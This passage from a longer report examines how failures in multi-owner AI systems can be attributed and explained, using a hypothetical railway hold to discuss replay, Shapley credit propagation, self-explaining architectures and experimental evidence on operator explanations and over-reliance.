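The formal version of the rule treats failure as inevitable only when every feasible continuation fails. A controller can nearly always press a button to object, so objecting counts as feasible even when it would be a guess. In this case it would have been close to a guess, because the controller couldn't tell from the word "unavailable" whether a fault was still likely after the track crew's call.

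A better rule would count a later check as a chance to recover only if the checker had the information, time and authority to make the correction deliberately. The decisive step would then be the gateway's earlier message, which left out the probability. Whether or not it is fair to blame someone who had so little control, the choice of rule affects what gets repaired. Reviewers using the amended rule would be more likely to recommend displaying the 0.62 than retraining the controller, which is the repair suggested by the original rule.

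The railway could test the two explanations by giving other controllers the same screen, phone call and 40 seconds in a simulator. If most of them let the hold stand, but object when the screen also displays 0.62, the missing number is a more convincing cause than one person's inattention.

### When different companies hold the pieces

In all of these experiments, the reviewer had one complete log, or at least every agent's output, and the researchers who used replay could rerun the whole team of agents. Investigators of a system of systems rarely have such complete records or the ability to rerun every agent. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures could not be attributed reliably from outputs alone, and an outsider may not even have all the outputs. Ma and colleagues could not replay the published Who&When logs because these contained messages but not the saved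 state of each agent. They had to rerun the tasks and save checkpoints along the way, which took considerable engineering work even though they could modify the software freely.

The accuracy figures therefore don't transfer directly to the railway, where they could be too high or too low. Missing records would make the cause harder to find. But the railway trace has only five components, compared with an average of 20 to 30 model calls in most of the TraceElephant runs, and anyone can rerun the gateway's rule by hand. The safest findings to apply are that reviewers identify the responsible component more often than the exact step, and that they do better when they can see what each component received.

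Separate owners could still replay a decision without handing over their software. The control centre would rerun the rescheduler with the status "available" and send the result to the train company, which would rerun the crew system and report whether the second train left on time. Each owner would need the software version and data from that morning, and would have to run the test on a copy disconnected from the live railway so that a replayed hold didn't stop a real train.

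This arrangement relies on each owner to report its result honestly, including the train company, which might prefer to find that its crew system made no difference. The owners could let an independent investigator watch the replays, or agree beforehand that each will first reproduce its original output. If an owner has retired the old model or refuses to take part, reviewers should mark that link as untested, even if the suspected cause is plausible.

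## How can one explanation be built from many components?

If each owner reruns its own system and reports the result, an investigator can spend several weeks piecing together an explanation of the nine-minute hold. The traffic controller has 40 seconds and needs a single answer, even though the reasons for the hold lie in a supplier's detector, a gateway and a rescheduler. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine such reasons into one explanation, but have built few of them.

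### An explainer for each component

Winikoff, who argued that explaining single components isn't enough, also proposed a design for joining their explanations. The design starts from an imagined investigation of a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. The investigator asks why the car didn't stop and learns that another car was close behind and that no alternative manoeuvre was possible. The investigator then asks about the second reason, and keeps asking questions until they find the underlying fault. The pedestrian was carrying packages that blocked the camera's view, so the image-processing module did not classify the pedestrian as human. The car therefore gave priority to avoiding the vehicles behind and beside it.

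To make such an exchange possible, Winikoff gives each component a recorder and an explainer. The recorder, or "black box", stores whatever later explanations will need. For a component that follows rules, this would include the facts that led it to choose a rule. The explainer is a program that uses a method suited to its component, since a method that works for an image classifier may be useless for a planner. The user deals only with one interface, which passes each question to one or more explainers and filters the answers according to what the user already knows.

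The user must be able to split an answer into parts and ask about any of them. An answer must also contain a reference to any other component it depends on. If a rule-based component changed lanes because of a report from a video component, the interface can use the reference to send the next question to the video component. Answers can include a level of confidence too.

In the railway example, the controller might ask why the train is on hold. The rescheduler's explainer would display two reasons, that the points were unavailable and that no parallel line was listed as open, each with a reference to the gateway. Selecting the first reason would show the estimate of 0.62 and the threshold of 0.60. Another step would lead to the supplier's explainer and the sensor readings.

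By the earlier estimates, other tasks take up 30 of the controller's 40 seconds. That leaves 10 seconds, enough for two follow-up questions at five seconds per answer. Two questions are just enough to reach the sensor readings, and only if every answer appears instantly. It would be more sensible to put the 0.62 in the first answer and leave the rest for investigators.

Winikoff wants the interface to hide the system's internal structure, because the user of a car sees it as a single system. This works less well for a railway, where the controller needs to know that the estimate comes from the supplier and the threshold from the infrastructure manager, at least to know whom to contact. In a system of systems, an explanation should probably name the owner responsible for each of its parts.

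### What the design leaves open

The interface has to work out where to send each question. A fixed index is enough if every component has its own distinct set of actions. Otherwise, the components could tag each action as they perform it, or the interface could send every question to all the explainers and ignore those that can't answer. But several components may have shaped one decision, and Winikoff leaves open what the interface should do when it receives no meaningful answer, or more than one.

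Loops would cause a related problem. In the earlier loop between the rescheduler and the crew system, a controller following the references would go back and forth between the two companies' explainers. The record numbers would help, because each pass around the loop creates new records. An interface could detect that the two systems keep alternating and display the loop itself as the explanation.

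How much the recorders should store is also unsettled. An explainer that works only from its recorder is separate from the component, but may need an enormous log. One that can also query the component needs less storage. It could show an image classifier variants of a picture to find out why the classifier missed a pedestrian. This works only while the owner still has the same version of the classifier.

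Winikoff also asks how people could verify that explanations are authentic and honest, and suggests protecting the recorders with encryption or separate hardware. Even then, a supplier could write an explainer that leaves out embarrassing evidence from the recordings. A court may also want information that an explanation of one decision would not contain, such as how often the system fails and what its developers did to reduce the risk. The paper presents all of this as a research agenda and does not report a working version.

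### One central explainer instead

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) takes the opposite approach and sends all of the system's information to a "Central Executive". Its example is a wheeled robot that inspects drums in a nuclear waste store. A program that works with explicit beliefs, goals and plans makes the high-level decisions, while learned models do narrower jobs such as classifying images. The Central Executive consists of this program and a single explainer. Other components can exchange messages directly if they send the executive a copy.

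Suppose the robot turns away from waypoint B and goes to waypoint C. The explainer already has the sensor reading, the belief that there was an obstacle, and the rule against collisions, so it can explain the turn without consulting another component. It can also explain actions the robot hasn't taken. If an inspector asks why the robot can't go to waypoint X, the executive evaluates the instruction without carrying it out, and the explainer reports that X is too close to a drum. A traffic controller could use similar dry runs during a quiet hour to learn what the rescheduler will and won't do.

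Luckcuck and colleagues had not implemented their design either. The design seems to suit a robot with one owner, but they point out that parts operating entirely separately from the components that make decisions and produce explanations are difficult to explain. Most parts of a system of systems are separate in this way. A supplier is unlikely to send another company a copy of every internal message, so Winikoff's design, in which each owner could run its own explainer and keep its own recorder, looks more realistic for the railway.

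### Passing credit back through a chain

Explainers for learned models often produce numbers instead of sentences, giving each input a share of the credit for the output. The rescheduler's explainer has access only to the rescheduler's own inputs, so it would attribute all nine minutes to the word "unavailable".

The usual way to divide credit is the Shapley value, the average over all orders that earlier split a delay among four causes. It comes from game theory, where players join a game one at a time and each receives credit for what they add. For player i out of m players:

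φᵢ = (1/m!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers all m! orders in which the players can join. For each order, S is the set of players who joined before player i, and v(S) is what those players achieve together. When the game is a model, the players are its inputs. An input that has joined takes its actual value, and the others take baseline values, such as those of an ordinary day. The shares always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

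Computing these values for a whole chain means running all of its models together many times, which nobody can do if each company keeps its model private. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, offer a shortcut. (This Chen did not write the TraceElephant paper.) Each owner divides the credit for its model's output among the inputs, then sends each input's share to the company whose model produced it. That company repeats the process with the following rule:

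credit for an input = its contribution to the change in the output × (credit received for the output ÷ total change in the output)

Chen and colleagues demonstrate this by imitating a bank's lending process with three models trained on data from real applications for home-equity credit. One model stood in for a fraud-scoring company, another for a credit-scoring company, and the third for a bank that used both scores. An explanation of the bank's model alone showed that the two scores were extremely important, which would not tell an applicant much. Tracing that importance back through the scoring models showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment.

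The companies would exchange only credits, not models, though they would all have to cooperate and use consistent baselines. To check the results, Chen and colleagues replaced the five most important of the 22 inputs with baseline values and measured how much the prediction changed. The shortcut performed about as well as the best methods that need access to every model, and was several orders of magnitude faster. This test shows that the credits reflect what the models do, but it doesn't measure whether an applicant would understand them.

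### 6.4 minutes or 4.5?

Suppose the railway's detector gives a fault probability of 0.20 on an ordinary day. On the morning of the hold, the vibration reading added 0.30 and the temperature reading added 0.12, which brought the estimate to 0.62. The total change was 0.42, so the rule passes the nine minutes back as follows:

- vibration: 0.30 × (9 ÷ 0.42) = about 6.4 minutes
- temperature: 0.12 × (9 ÷ 0.42) = about 2.6 minutes.

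The Shapley values for the whole chain are different. There are only four combinations of readings to consider:

| Readings that differ from an ordinary day | Estimate | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | None |
| Vibration only | 0.50 | None |
| Temperature only | 0.32 | None |
| Both | 0.62 | Nine minutes |

Neither reading reaches the 0.60 threshold alone, so whichever is added second is credited with all nine minutes. Each reading is second in one of the two possible orders, so its average credit is 4.5 minutes.

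Chen and colleagues state that their rule is exact when every model in the chain is linear and otherwise only approximates the Shapley values. A threshold is far from linear. The rule spreads the nine minutes evenly over the rise from 0.20 to 0.62, although the train was not affected until the estimate reached 0.60.

The error can be more serious. If vibration had added 0.45 instead of 0.30, it would have stopped the train by itself. The Shapley values would then be nine minutes for vibration and zero for temperature, but the rule would still assign 1.9 minutes to temperature. An engineer might investigate a temperature reading that had no effect on the hold.

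Neither pair of numbers measures how much time a different reading would have saved. With ordinary vibration, the estimate would have been 0.32 and the train would have left on time, saving nine minutes rather than 6.4 or 4.5. An ordinary temperature would also have saved nine minutes. A controller who took "6.4 minutes from vibration" literally would expect a 2.6-minute hold with ordinary vibration, but these settings can't produce a hold of that length.

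The first pair shows how much each reading moved the estimate, which the supplier may want to know. The second shows that both readings were necessary for the hold. It would be clearer to tell the controller that the estimate is 0.62, that the threshold is 0.60, and that either reading alone would have left the estimate below the threshold. If an interface displays credits, it should name the method used to calculate them. A large difference between the two methods' results is a useful warning of a threshold or something similar in the chain.

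An explanation also depends on the baseline. Chen and colleagues explained a model's prediction of a 74-year-old man's risk of death. His age and sex were important when the baseline was the general population, but when it was other older men, his sex no longer mattered and his physical activity mattered much more. If the railway's supplier compared the reading with other hot days, the estimate would start at 0.32, and both methods would attribute all nine minutes to vibration.

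Both methods also omit the threshold, because it's a setting and not an input. They give all the credit to the sensor readings, even though the replays showed that a threshold of 0.65 would have released the train. The owners should not use these shares to divide a bill, because the infrastructure manager would pay nothing for its choice of threshold.

Chen and colleagues suggest that, where feasible, exact methods or simpler models may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions. The companies could easily test all four combinations of the two readings here, but 20 readings would have more than a million combinations.

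### Systems that explain themselves

In the designs so far, somebody has to ask a question. Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a cycle in which the system can also detect that it should explain something. They call it MAB-EX, after its four phases:

1. Monitor the system, its surroundings and possibly the user.
2. Analyse the data for a need to explain, such as a question or a departure from the usual behaviour.
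3. Build an explanation from a model of what causes what.
4. Explain it in a form that suits the recipient, who may be an engineer, a passenger or another system.

Their example is a road with one lane closed for repairs. Approaching cars register with a controller, which tells each one to pass or stop. A driver whose lane looks clear may be puzzled when told to stop. The reasons are an oncoming car in the narrow section, which the driver may not be able to see yet, and an emergency vehicle that has registered from the far side. As on the railway, the reasons are outside the system the person is using.

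The third phase is usually the hardest. Designers can draw a tree by hand, with an event such as "vehicle stops" at the top and possible reasons below, each with a condition that software can check. This requires few changes to the system but covers only events that the designers foresaw. The alternative is a model that runs alongside the system and can also simulate what would happen next, but it takes more work to create. When something happens that the model can't explain, Blumreiter and colleagues would have a learning algorithm or human experts update it, so the explanation might not be available until the event happens again.

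*From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) points out that such a layer can be added to an existing system. The explaining system can also be separate from the one it explains. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) gives the example of a smart-home app that explains a coffee machine. Similarly, the control centre could explain the gateway by running software that received the gateway's inputs. That software could alert the controller whenever a hold depends on an estimate within, say, 0.05 of the threshold.

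An explanation also has to fit what its recipient already believes. Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, summarise a formal version of this idea:

M, B + X ⊨ T

M is the recipient's understanding of how the system works, B is what the recipient believes about the situation, X is the explanation, and T is the thing to be explained. The symbol ⊨ means that T follows from the rest. For the controller, T is the hold, and B includes the track crew's report that the points work. "The points are unavailable" explains the hold but seems to contradict that report. A better X would be that the gateway has not received the crew's report and is using an estimate of 0.62. This explains the hold without giving the controller a reason to stop believing the crew.

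Dominik and Drechsler complain that most proposals for self-explaining systems are high-level and give few clear steps for building one. They suggest generating explanations from the structured scenarios that some developers already write to specify and test software. A scenario for the gateway might read, "Given a threshold of 0.60, when an estimate of 0.60 or more arrives, then the gateway reports the points as unavailable." This would work well for the gateway because somebody specified its behaviour, but much less well for the detector because its model learned from data.

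MAB-EX itself may need additions. In a bachelor's thesis, *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study*, Leue (2025) collected 77 requirements for self-explaining systems from the literature and derived another 21 from the needs of users of a transport management system. The requirements that researchers had explicitly built into MAB-EX did not cover all of these users' needs.

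### How far such systems have got

*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews 105 studies and proposes six levels of self-explainability. The railway examples in the table are not from the paper.

| Level | What the system can do | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no explanation | The screen shows only the hold |
| 1 | Makes an explanation available while running | The controller can open the reason |
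| 2 | Detects when behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted | The reason appears when a hold is unusual |
| 3 | Adapts explanations to different groups | The supplier's engineers also get the sensor readings |
| 4 | Adjusts explanations to the individual or expands them on request | The controller can ask why the points are unavailable |
| 5 | Explains all past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to everyone relevant | The controller can also ask what would happen if the train left now |

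Only 24 of the studies met the review's definition of self-explainability, which requires a system to generate explanations of its behaviour while it runs. Of these, 11 were only concepts, eight had reached Level 1 and five had reached Level 2. Those five covered a smart home, a model car, an aircraft assembly line, a driving simulator and the detection of camouflaged objects. Nobody had fully implemented anything above Level 2. MAB-EX is a concept for a higher level, which the review gives as Level 4 in its text but Level 3 in its table.

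The smart-home system resembles Winikoff's design. Small explanatory components each monitor one part of the home, and a central component combines their information into text for the resident. This suggests the basic arrangement can work, at least as a proof of concept in a single home.

Beyer and colleagues searched in April 2025, mainly for terms such as "self-explaining" and "self-diagnosis", so they will have missed newer systems and some that are described in other words. Their levels also heavily favour systems that explain without being asked. A system that only answers questions gets Level 1 at best, so Winikoff's interface might rank below a system that produces one unhelpful sentence unprompted. An investigator probably cares more about whether an explanation can trace a cause into another company's system, which the levels don't measure.

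The review also found no accepted standard for evaluating self-explanations. Researchers choose measures that seem sensible for their own case, such as accuracy or readability, and many avoid studies with users because these are slow and expensive. None of the self-explaining systems had been tested for robustness, for example by checking whether a slight change in the input produces a completely different explanation. Such a test would be valuable on the railway, where a change from 0.59 to 0.60 reverses the gateway's report. Without shared measures, researchers can't reliably tell which of the 24 approaches explains best.

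### A narrator for a dozen vehicles

Wark, Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues describe a more ambitious system in OZCHI's *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), a collection of workshop papers. An international defence team built a control system called AIM to show that one operator could supervise more than a dozen autonomous vehicles of different kinds. In such a system, one new piece of information can change the map, the limits on where vehicles may go and the tasks available to them, and the operator may not see why.

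AIM therefore includes a provenance tracker, which monitors the central hub where the components exchange messages. It uses the PROV standard to record which reports, tasks, software and people contributed to each result. In the team's test case, an update to an intelligence report leads to a recommendation that the operator reconsider an aircraft's task. The software traces that recommendation back through the records. It arranges what it finds as a tree, with more detail at each level, and prunes the tree to suit the operator's workload and existing knowledge.

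The operator gets a notification when an explanation is available and can play it. An animated human figure describes the sequence of events while a table shows the timeline and a map highlights the places and vehicles involved. The tracker records dependencies between components as they occur, so nobody has to write them out in advance.

Software could produce a similar account from the railway's linked records by working back from R-57 to G-302 and D-881 and turning the three records into a few spoken sentences. AIM has the advantage of a central hub, whereas the railway's companies would have to share their records with one another. Provenance also shows only which information went into a result, so an investigator would still need a replay to rule out inputs that made no difference.

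AIM is not among the 24 approaches in Beyer and colleagues' review, but it would probably reach at least Level 2, since it detects changes and offers explanations unprompted. Wark and colleagues report no test with operators, so it is unclear from their paper whether a spoken account of one aircraft's new task would help or distract someone supervising a dozen other vehicles.

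## Do explanations help operators make better decisions?

Experiments on explanations are easy to misread because an explanation can affect at least three things. It can improve operators' understanding of what the AI does and why. It can change their trust in the AI, which should match the AI's reliability. It can also improve their decisions, for example if a traffic controller objects to more of the needless holds but no more of the necessary ones.

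An operator can have one of these without the others. The controller might know exactly how an estimate of 0.62 led to the hold and still not have time to object. A controller who distrusts every hold would be right to release this train, but might also release the next one onto faulty points.

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (2022) recommends measuring understanding, trust and workload as well as performance. To test understanding, researchers can ask people what the AI is doing, why, and what it will do next, and compare their answers with the facts. Researchers should also compare people's trust in the AI with its reliability. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, but this can't show whether the trust was justified.

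### Recent experiments with trained operators

Much of the recent work with trained operators comes from air traffic control. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) studied 21 people at a French aviation school. Eleven were experts with an average of 15 years' experience, and ten were students near the end of their training. In a simulator, an AI planner proposed course changes to keep aircraft apart. One version of the screen showed only the proposed change. The other added a heatmap that marked in green where an aircraft could safely go and in red where it would come too close to another.

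With the heatmap, participants scored lower on a workload index based on brain activity and were more willing to use the tool. Both results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.034 and p = 0.048). The heatmap accounted for 7.2% of the variation in willingness and 1.6% of the variation in workload, which came mostly from differences between people.

The heatmap did not significantly change whether participants expected the tool to make them faster or more accurate. The results include no measurements of actual speed or accuracy, so they can't show whether anyone made better decisions. In interviews, the experts favoured the plain solution and warned that heatmaps could hide critical information. Participants saw more value in the heatmap for training and planning than for live traffic.

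In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers thought aloud while watching two AI agents direct simulated traffic. The screen highlighted the aircraft that constrained each decision. This helped the controllers spot a mistake by the simpler agent, which had treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it at 12 knots, a speed the controllers considered negligible. The more complex agent showed its complete plans, which one controller found "a lot to interpret".

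Trust sometimes fell during these sessions because the controllers thought the agents' work was below professional standards. If they were right, the fall in trust was a good outcome. The findings are preliminary, with no comparison group and no measure of the controllers' own decisions, so they are evidence only about understanding and trust.

Evidence from other industries is thinner. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 people with training in chemical engineering worked in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, in four groups of 23 with different levels of support. One group had an AI adviser, so the design can show whether AI support helps, but not whether explaining the AI's advice does. For power grids, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in control rooms as still at an early stage. Air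 traffic controllers and drone experts surveyed for *Towards a unified taxonomy* (2025) considered transparency especially important when automation fails, but this is an opinion about prototypes, not a measure of performance.

The clearest recent performance gain comes from a laboratory control task. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025), participants who were told about a specific weakness of the AI supporting them outperformed those who had the same kind of support without the warning, particularly when the AI made a mistake. The warning did not affect trust once participants had used the system.

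Operators can get this kind of explanation in training rather than during the work itself. The railway could tell its controllers beforehand that the gateway never receives the track crew's reports, which would use none of the 40 seconds.

### Earlier experiments with several vehicles

In many older experiments, one person directs several uncrewed vehicles with advice from an AI agent. Researchers vary how much the screen shows about the agent's plan, reasons and uncertainty. In a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, cited in the National Academies report, showing the agent's reasons increased correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection of bad advice by 12%. Also showing its uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. Participants did not report a higher workload.

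This suggests that showing the 0.62 would help the traffic controller mainly when the hold is needless. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports another vehicle experiment, in which a more transparent display led to more accurate use of the advice, faster correct decisions and lower perceived workload. But telling people whether the automation was somewhat or highly confident did not improve accuracy.

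The two results may be compatible. A label such as "somewhat confident" is hard to combine with other evidence, whereas a controller who sees 0.62 can weigh it against the track crew's call. It is unclear whether controllers would do this in 40 seconds. The National Academies report also cites experiments in which confidence displays affected how long people took to decide.

Many of these experiments combine a recommendation with extra information about it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the two. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. Extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, although the researchers had expected it to be most useful without one. Participants with a high level of extra information also decided faster and reported a lower workload than those with a medium level.

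A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, likewise includes studies in which transparency helped people accept correct proposals, reject incorrect ones and respond faster. But the participants in such experiments are often not operators. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 undergraduates chose between two vehicles in each of 150 simulated missions. Based on their earlier experiments, the researchers planned for an effect of d = 0.43 on accuracy, which means that roughly two in three people would choose more accurately with the more transparent display.

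By a standard calculation, an experiment with 21 people would detect an effect that size only about half the time, so we should be cautious about small studies of controllers that find no effect. *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* compared a display that presented the automation's variables explicitly with one that let people infer them. It found no significant differences in acceptance, workload or frustration, but it had only 16 participants, split into two groups.

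### The 2024 meta-analysis

The broadest evidence covers people working with AI in general, rather than control rooms specifically. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments in which people worked with AI on tasks such as classifying images. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, later reanalysed the same studies to see whether learning the right answer after each case made a difference.

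| Comparison | g | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Same, where the person was better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 | Vaccaro and colleagues |
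| Person with AI and explanations, against the better of the two alone; feedback given | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | Berger and colleagues |
| Same, without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | Berger and colleagues |

AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. When identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI.

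On average, neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence made a significant difference to these results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on both. That seems premature for control rooms, where a traffic controller may use the same rescheduler for years. The experiments varied widely, and according to Berger and colleagues, the typical one was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice or feedback.

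The reanalysis gives some reason to think that explanations work better when people can check them against outcomes. But only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and none of them experimentally compared people who received it with people who didn't. Papers with feedback may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative.

If they are right, the railway has a problem that a better explanation won't solve, because a controller who lets a hold stand may never learn whether the points worked. The owners could fix this by attaching the inspection result to each decision trace and sending it to the controller at the end of the shift.

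### When the AI is wrong

Average accuracy can hide whether people catch the AI's mistakes, which is the outcome that matters most in supervision. Suppose the rescheduler proposes 100 holds, of which 80 are necessary. Without explanations, a controller accepts 70 of the necessary holds and objects to 10 of the 20 needless ones, making 80 correct decisions. With persuasive explanations, the controller accepts 78 of the necessary holds but objects to only four of the needless ones, making 82 correct decisions. Accuracy is higher, but the controller catches fewer than half as many mistakes.

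These numbers are invented, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues described a similar problem with real studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the best team. In those conditions, people can raise their scores just by agreeing with the AI more often.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that interfaces with explanations increased over-reliance on the AI, and that better understanding and greater trust could partly account for this. Even empty explanations carry some risk. The National Academies committee cites studies in which explanations that added nothing meaningful still increased trust.

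The explanation may also be wrong when the advice is right. *Don't be Fooled* (2024), a study with 160 participants, found that incorrect explanations of correct advice led people to adopt flawed reasoning and perform worse, both while the AI was helping them and afterwards. A study that measured accuracy only while people had the AI's help would miss the later harm. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a study with 136 participants, also found that imperfect explanations affected reliance and team performance. On the railway, a controller who learned from a faulty explanation that hot weather causes most holds might apply that lesson for months.

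However, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* that explanations helped, arguing that people can then check a prediction against their own knowledge of the field. This requires both that knowledge and time to use it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning to the user, with 474 participants on route-finding and proofreading tasks. It concludes that partial explanations can be valuable where over-reliance is a serious risk, but a controller with 40 seconds can't do much of that reasoning.

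The content of the explanation may account for some of these differences. In the experiments by Rieger and Mercado, people who learned where the AI was weak or how uncertain it was handled its mistakes better. An explanation that gives only reasons for the AI's answer is closer to advocacy. The experiments used different tasks and participants, so this pattern is plausible but not established. If it holds, it is another reason to tell the controller that the estimate is only 0.62 and that the gateway has no inspection report.

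### Live displays or later explanations?

The National Academies committee explicitly offers as opinion its view that live displays matter most under time pressure, and explanations mainly for later. The evidence for live displays is fairly good. The committee cites a review of 15 studies that found significant support for transparency as a remedy when automation leaves people out of touch with the task. But the displays in these studies showed very different kinds of information, and the committee says more research is needed on which kinds are most valuable in real time.

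The committee also cites Miller's opposing view that people in demanding military settings may be too overloaded to evaluate an AI, even from a live display. They would therefore need the information beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in reviews. The committee treats when to provide this information as an open research question whose answer may depend on the operation.

Some designers already provide different information at different times. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that lets controllers replay an AI agent's decisions step by step. The designers intend it for training and review because they think that much detail would burden controllers unnecessarily in routine operations. The experts in Toulouse had similar worries about the heatmap.

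On the railway, the 0.62 and the missing inspection report would belong on the live screen, and the rest could wait for a review after the shift. Both items also explain the hold, so display and explanation overlap. The choice of what to show live should depend on whether the controller can take it in within the few seconds available.

### Wood's dog

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that explanations are much use to people in the field. Nobody reads a weapon's explanations during the mission if it operates without supervision. When somebody is supervising it, a short explanation may omit the factor that is about to cause a mistake, and a long one takes too much time to read. Wood thinks soldiers mainly need to predict what a system will do, and that they learn to do so by training with that particular system.

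The analogy is with dog handlers. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasoning, but its handler usually knows whether it will behave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by a pet dog called Buddy, including searching for food that Buddy suspects is there and searching for food that Buddy knows is there. A stranger with a written description of all six would still struggle to tell them apart, because recognizing sniffing that is "faster than usual" requires knowing how Buddy usually sniffs.

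Wood also worries that explanations could make matters worse. Commanders might assume that anyone can run an explainable system, or treat explainability as a "check box" and neglect joint training. One of Wood's examples is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units. An explanation of the software would have fixed none of these problems.

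Wood's argument is based on examples rather than experiments, but it fits the evidence from control rooms fairly well. It also does not rule out explanations for design and troubleshooting. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, a literature review by Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023), similarly found that developers need information about how a model works internally, while end users need information about its results and behaviour.

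The analogy is weakest where several owners are involved. A handler learns by watching the dog. If the handler sat in another building and a colleague radioed only the word "sniffing", years of experience would not reveal which of the six kinds of sniffing it was. The traffic controller is in this position because the gateway turns every estimate into one of two words, which removes the signs the controller would need to become familiar with the system.

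Owners can also replace an AI system overnight. The 2019 power disruption showed that trains of the same class can run different software, so experience with one train may be a poor guide to the next. The National Academies committee reaches the opposite conclusion from Wood. It expects the need for both live transparency and explanations to grow, because AI systems may change faster than people can retrain.

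An unfamiliar case raises the same difficulty even if nothing has changed. A handler predicts from past behaviour, and an operator who faces a combination of faults for the first time has little relevant behaviour to predict from. An explanation of what the AI has and hasn't taken into account could be very useful if the operator has ten minutes to decide, but Wood is probably right that it comes too late if there are only 40 seconds.

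Troubleshooting also overlaps with operations more than Wood's division suggests. A controller may be the first to notice that holds at one set of points are often needless, and has to know whether to phone the supplier or the infrastructure manager. An investigator later needs reasons as well as records, and can't get those reasons from the controller's intuition.

Joint training can include explanations. Controllers could train on replays of real holds, seeing the full explanation and the inspection result for each, and then work live with only the estimate and a list of known weaknesses. This would give them the familiarity that Wood wants and the feedback that Berger and colleagues think explanations require.

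### One person and one adviser

In these experiments, people typically get AI advice from one source, sometimes even when they direct several vehicles. None of the experiments compares an explanation of one component with one that traces the decision into another owner's system. Real control rooms can't yet provide the missing evidence. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a power-grid control room, as a standalone tool.

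We therefore can't tell whether operators would catch an error that began upstream. In a typical experiment, the AI misjudges a case that the participant can also examine. The rescheduler's reasoning is correct but its input is poor, so a controller who checks the reasoning will find nothing wrong. People might miss such errors more often than the published figures suggest, or less often if they have another source of information, such as the track crew.

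The results don't show whether better individual decisions would improve the whole system. Experiments usually score each case separately, but on the railway an objection to one hold can change the crew roster and delay other trains. A controller might make more correct objections and still increase delays across the network. The experiments also don't show what happens when a supplier updates its model after people have learned from explanations of the old one.

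Researchers could use a simulator to answer the question about upstream errors. They would plant some errors in the rescheduler and others in the detector, and controllers would work with two screens, one that shows only the rescheduler's reason and one that also shows the detector's estimate and its owner. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the vehicle experiments, the researchers would need about 45 controllers, more than twice as many as took part in Toulouse.

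## Why do operators need to influence AI decisions as well as understand them?

Suppose the simulator experiment goes well, and controllers who see the detector's estimate spot nearly every error that began upstream. The trains will still leave late unless the controllers can do something about those errors. The case for giving operators influence as well as explanations has four premises:

- Operators sometimes have information that the AI lacks.
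- An AI component will sooner or later meet conditions that its designers did not plan for.
- A person can fairly answer only for what they could have changed.
- Understanding a decision without any means to act on it leaves the outcome as it was.

The traffic controller clearly has information that the software lacks, since no software received the track crew's report. But the rescheduler also has information that the controller lacks, such as the position of every train on the network. The controller's information is therefore a good reason to let them correct the record of whether the points work, but a weaker reason to let them redo the timetable by hand. As the map showed, the railway lets the controller redo the timetable but not correct the record.

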